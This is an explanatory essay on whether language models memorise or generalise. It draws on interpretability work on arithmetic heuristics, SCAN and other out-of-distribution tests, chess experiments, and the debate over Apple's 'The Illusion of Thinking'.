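Language models trained on ordinary text seem to add differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four of them, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". It used only problems that the models answered correctly.

The researchers first used activation patching. While the model worked on "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's activations with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted. This identified a circuit, a small set of components that mostly determines the answer. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance. A probe could read the answer reliably only at the last position and from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the researchers concentrated on the later layers. About 200 neurons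 in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough for the task.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond to a feature of a single number, such as whether the first is even. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to a heuristic of this kind.

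Rules this crude can give an exact answer when they are combined. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, a second raises those of results that end in 8, and a third raises those of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158, the correct answer, fits the third. In the real model, many more neurons each add a little to the score of the right answer.

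Two ablation experiments support this account. In the first, removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. The loss was only partial because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. In the second, the researchers removed neurons from several heuristics that fitted a particular problem. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it far less.

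### No table and no single algorithm

This result doesn't test the argument from held-out success, because Nikankin and colleagues selected problems the model got right, whether or not they were new to it. The model's capacity doesn't rule out a memorised table of answers either. There are 501,501 additions of two whole numbers with a total of no more than 1,000, and storing each answer takes about 10 bits, so a complete table would need about 5 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, Llama 3 8B could hold about 29 billion bits.

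The evidence against a lookup table therefore has to come from inside the model. If every problem had its own entry, problems with results between 150 and 180 would have no reason to fail together. A neuron for that range covers about 26,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000, and it would respond as readily to subtractions absent from the training data as to those in it. A collection of such neurons can generalise to new problems without any procedure like the column addition taught in schools.

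Neither the small transformer trained on modular addition nor the language models work from a table of whole sums, so it would be correct to infer this from their good accuracy on new sums. Inferring that they use a single general algorithm would be correct for the small transformer but, if Nikankin and colleagues are correct, wrong for the language models. The language models' errors are consistent with their using many heuristics instead. The problems the language model got wrong had, on average, slightly more matching heuristics than the ones it got right, but those heuristics gave the correct answer less support.

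It is harder to show that an algorithm is absent than that one is present.

Earlier analyses of modular multiplication found activity spread across all frequencies, which suggested a much messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent messiness came from the choice of analysis. Every number on the 113-hour clock except 0 is a power of 3, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, the activity is concentrated in a few frequencies, as it is for addition. A different analysis might likewise reveal a tidier description of arithmetic in language models. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

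### How much of a large model researchers can explain

All the complete or nearly complete explanations so far concern small networks or narrow tasks. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one layer doing one kind of sum, and they say that larger models would require automated methods. The circuits found in language models are incomplete. The arithmetic circuit, for example, leaves 9% of its important neurons unclassified.

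Some explanations of a model's internals may also be illusions. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard statistics of the time, found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports that probing, and even some causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Evidence from inside a model can therefore fit more than one explanation, just as test scores can. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

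It is hard to identify a model's mechanisms by reading its weights directly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that two components can have a strong connection even if they are never active together on real text. Such a connection looks like part of a mechanism but does nothing useful. They study this problem in a single-layer transformer.

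Two leading research groups have turned away from seeking complete explanations of how models work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct practical use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The team now gives priority to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for problems that don't appear in its written reasoning. This is a choice of priorities, made partly because of urgent safety needs, so it doesn't show that a full explanation is impossible, though one is unlikely soon for the largest models.

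Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons, counting their positive and negative activity separately, have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. If it holds up, circuits will be much easier to find. That alone would not show whether a model uses a grammar or a set of shortcuts. Most of the important arithmetic neurons were also easy to interpret, but researchers still needed ablations to find out how they worked together.

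## What failure outside the distribution shows

A network can answer nearly every new example from its training distribution correctly and then fail on examples of a different kind. Such failures count against the claim that the model has learned a fully general rule, but they don't show that its earlier success was only memory, because a lookup table would have failed the earlier test too.

### SCAN's systematic splits

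In 2018, Lake and Baroni's best network scored 99.8% on a random split of SCAN. They also tried three splits whose test commands differ systematically from the training commands.

The length split puts all 16,990 commands with answers of up to 22 actions in the training set and the other 3,920, with answers of 24 to 48 actions, in the test set. One test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions. Both halves of this command appeared in training, but always in shorter combinations. The best of the 180 designs averaged 20.8% accuracy on the test set. The design that did best across all the experiments got 13.8% of the test commands right, almost all of them commands with the shortest answers, and its accuracy fell sharply between 25 and 26 actions.

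For the "jump" split, the training set contained every command without "jump", such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left", plus the single command "jump", repeated until it made up about a tenth of training. The test set was the remaining 7,706 commands, such as "jump twice". The best design got 1.2% of them right. When Lake and Baroni treated "turn left" in the same way, the best design scored 90.3%.

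The two results differ because the left-turn action appears in many of the training answers, while the jump action appears only in the answer to "jump". The answer to "walk left" is a left turn followed by a walk, so a network trained on "turn left" only as a separate command is still trained on the left-turn action in thousands of longer answers. Lake and Baroni also compared the vectors that the network computed for different commands. "Run" was close to "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The nearest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had apparently not grouped "jump" with the other verbs.

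Even the success with "turn left" was not what one would expect from a rule, because one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

### Later models on the same tests

Much larger models still struggle with these splits when trained on SCAN in the ordinary way. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two open language models, first by imitating correct answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the quality of the complete answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the better of two reward schemes.

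| Model | Length split | "Turn left" split |
|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent network, 2018 | 20.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation only | 11.9 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement learning | 23.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation only | 18.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 79.1 |

The 2018 figures are the best of 180 designs, so the comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, but the newer models don't show the large improvement one might expect. The same two models did better on COGS, scoring 81–84% on a test that asks for the logical form of English sentences with familiar words in new roles. Small transformers in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) scored zero on the "jump" split throughout training.

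Different training can remove the problem. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes MIRAGE, a model trained on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN commands. It scored 99.6% on SCAN overall and was nearly perfect on every split. The failures of 2018 therefore reflect how those networks learned rather than a limit on what neural networks can do.

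### Why the lookup table does not come back

Three hypotheses predict different results on two tests, one with new examples from the training distribution and one with examples that differ systematically from those in training.

| Hypothesis | New examples, same distribution | Shifted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | guesses | guesses |
| Shortcut tied to the training distribution | right | wrong |
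| General rule, reliably applied | right | right |

Success on the i.i.d. test followed by failure outside the distribution fits a model that has learned a shortcut. We would expect a model to fail outside the distribution whether it used a shortcut or a lookup table, so this failure hardly changes the i.i.d. test's evidence against a lookup table.

The length split provides some evidence against a table of stored answers. Every test answer is longer than any in the training set, so such a table would score zero. A score of 20.8% means about 815 correct answers. Stored answers would also always be wrong on the "jump" split, but the networks scored barely above zero there.

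A contaminated first test would be different, because a lookup table could then have passed it.

### The same network inside and outside its training range

Lake and Baroni trained a new network for each split, so the network that failed on "jump" was not the one that scored 99.8% on the random split. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* makes a cleaner comparison by testing each trained network on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples.

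The task was to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each step. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6 and adds 1, giving 7. The researchers trained the same six-layer transformer in two ways. A chain-of-thought model writes all its steps into one text and can look back at any of them. A recursive model starts a fresh text for each subproblem and returns only the answer.

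With enough training examples, both did almost perfectly on new expressions from the same distribution. The researchers then trained on expressions whose worked solutions were under 595 tokens and tested on expressions with longer solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Length of solution, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 (within the training range) | 99.6 | 99.6 |
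| 1–1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 3–5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

With ten possible digits, guessing would score about 10%, so the chain-of-thought model went from almost perfect to no better than guessing. A test confined to the training range would not have distinguished the two models. The recursive model may do better partly because its texts stay short. Its accuracy dropped most in the last row, where some subproblems also became longer than any in training.

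The chain-of-thought model had learned to rely on planted shortcuts, following the planted signal in 70–99% of cases across six experiments. In one of them, a value computed deep inside the expression always equalled the final answer during training. When the researchers broke this link, the model got only 7% of the answers right and gave the deep value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that value while working out the final answer, scored 87%.

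These wrong answers are evidence against a lookup table. The model found a particular value in an expression it had never seen and copied it, which requires a rule, even if it was the wrong one. A model of this kind could also have implemented the right rule. The researchers prove that a chain-of-thought transformer at most a constant factor larger than the recursive one can simulate it, and they attribute the failure to a bias toward simpler rules that fit the training data.

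### Chess positions of decreasing familiarity

Without access to the training data of commercial models, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used records of human play to estimate which positions would be familiar. They collected 500 positions of each of these kinds:

- **Familiar:** opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million master games.
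- **Intermediate:** positions reached by ten random moves on each side, none of them in the database.
- **Random:** boards with both kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move. A chess engine measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, up to 1,000. An illegal move counted as 1,000. The table gives the results for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

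| Model | Measure | Familiar | Intermediate | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. In one random position, White's king was in check, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed a knight capture that ignored the check.

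Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. The decline in move quality is harder to interpret, since random positions may also be harder to play. But difficulty could cause illegal moves too. In a standard opening, a model can play a common move without checking that it is legal, whereas on a random board it has to work out from a line of text where every piece stands and whether the king is in check.

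Extra reasoning at a moderate setting reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in intermediate ones and 65% in random ones. It used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one, where it still lost an average of 2.99 pawns, roughly the value of a knight. GPT-5 had evidently learned more about legal and sensible moves than it could apply in a quick answer, but even long reasoning did not make it reliable.

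Pleiss and colleagues define memorisation as accurate performance within the training distribution, so any success on familiar positions counts as memorisation, whatever mechanism produces it. If memorisation instead means looking up stored positions, the intermediate group is evidence against it, because Gemini named a legal move in 92% of these positions even though they came from random moves and were absent from the database.

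### When the rule is not the problem

A model may fail a shifted test for reasons that have little to do with whether it has learned a rule.

A network may fail outside the distribution because the training data doesn't determine the right answer. Lake and Baroni suspect that seeing "jump" only on its own gives a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Given that data, "jump" might be an expression that never combines with anything. When they added 8 combined commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the others was 15%. With 16 it was 70%, and with 32 it was 90%. As in question formation, the original failure shows which of several generalisations consistent with the data the network learned. Still, a learner that treated all verbs alike should have needed only one or two examples, so the slow improvement counts against a general rule.

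Long answers are a separate source of errors. In the length experiment, Lake and Baroni prevented the network from stopping before it had produced the right number of actions. This raised the best design's accuracy from 20.8% to 60.2%, so many of its errors came from stopping too early. But accuracy still fell from 96% on answers of 24 actions to 23% on answers of 48.

Small errors also accumulate, so a score that accepts only perfect answers can hide a mostly correct procedure. If a model gets each action right 95% of the time, independently, it will get a 30-action answer completely right only 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% of the time. Fu and Liu found a similar pattern in Llama's answers on the length split. On average, 92% of the positions in an answer fitted the correct pattern of repeated and changing actions, but only 23% of the answers were completely correct.

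A model may also be able to write down a procedure but not carry it out. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment with two reasoning models of 4 and 30 billion parameters. After a model had solved a problem by writing and running a program, the researchers left the program in view but stopped the model from running code again. Accuracy was then below 1%, even when the model could revise its answers. When it could run code, the larger model often solved much harder problems in a single run. It could write down a general solution, so its failure without running code was not evidence that it lacked one.

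### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

These explanations were central to a 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Close to that size, the models also began to write less working, although they were well below their length limits. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

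The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs and 255 for eight. Claude was nearly perfect with five discs and began to fail at around eight.

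Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models had hit output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 discs needs some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000-token limit for Claude and DeepSeek. Some outputs also included a note that a long list was being cut short. In another puzzle, where pairs of people cross a river, the larger versions had no solution, because a boat for three cannot carry six or more pairs across under the rules. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

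Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper to remove the puzzles that were too long or impossible, and replied that the failures began well within the limits. A solution for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came at around the 40th of the 255 moves. Most models failed the river puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. The reply is convincing about the hard limit on output, but less so about the possibility that models put less effort into tedious tasks, because a model that does this may still print a list of moves with an early mistake.

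Accumulated errors could also produce an apparent collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2% of the time. If every move had the same independent chance *p* of being right, then *p*²⁵⁵ = 0.182, so *p* would be about 99.3%. The same *p* would give these success rates:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

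An error rate below 1% per move would therefore look like a sudden loss of ability. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before the 50th with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, and it still collapsed at eight discs. This rules out unlucky token choices, but not systematic mistakes in following the procedure.

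The researchers were surprised that putting the algorithm in the prompt did not improve accuracy. One would expect this result if the models already knew the algorithm but had trouble carrying it out. The programs that Lawsen collected fit that explanation, but they are poor evidence of generalisation, because the web has many Tower of Hanoi programs and a model could have recalled one.

The results on the river puzzle are hard to explain if the models only recall answers. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions are rare on the web, but puzzle collections have long included the three-pair version, with jealous husbands in place of agents. A model that relied on recall should therefore have had an answer to that version available.

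Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, took the paper as support for a position he has held since 1998, that neural networks generalise within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it. The first half of that position is also the conclusion of the argument from held-out success, so one of the best-known critics of language models accepts that they are not lookup tables. Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes with eight discs, but he replies that people invented computers to do such tasks reliably, and that a general artificial intelligence should do no worse. It is fair to expect that reliability from a useful system, but a person who loses track during the 255 moves may still understand the puzzle.

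### Approximate retrieval and new proofs

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, proposes that "approximate retrieval" could explain both the successes and the failures. He places it between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model's written working adds text to its context that makes a suitable answer more probable, rather than recording a chain of inferences, much as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory. In support, his laboratory found that replacing a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text did not harm its performance on a formal reasoning task.

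Approximate retrieval resembles an exemplar model far more than a lookup table, so success on held-out examples is no evidence against it. But the hypothesis doesn't specify how different a problem must be before retrieval fails. Kambhampati attributes Apple's results to a limit on how many steps a model can follow, and accepts that newer models appear to have raised it. Unless the limit can be measured independently, almost any score is consistent with the hypothesis. The chess results partly fit the hypothesis, since play got worse as positions became less familiar. However, extra reasoning reduced GPT-5's losses by 65% on random boards, where there should have been little to retrieve.

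Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. If he is right, the collapse was specific to the older models. That would not show how the newer ones succeed, because a model could solve longer puzzles either by following the algorithm more reliably or by retrieving from a larger stock of worked examples.

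Proofs of open problems are stronger evidence against memorisation than longer puzzles are. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be the same distance apart. Its training data could not have contained the proof, because nobody had found one, and the chance of guessing a correct proof is negligible. A single such success therefore rules out a lookup table as thoroughly as a large held-out test does. It is weaker evidence against approximate retrieval, since a new proof may combine familiar steps. It also doesn't show what next-word prediction achieves by itself, because reasoning models receive further training, often with rewards for correct answers, and write long chains of working before they answer. Bubeck says that the model reasoned as a person would, without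 a proof checker, and that anyone can read its working. However, OpenAI released a summary instead, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models.
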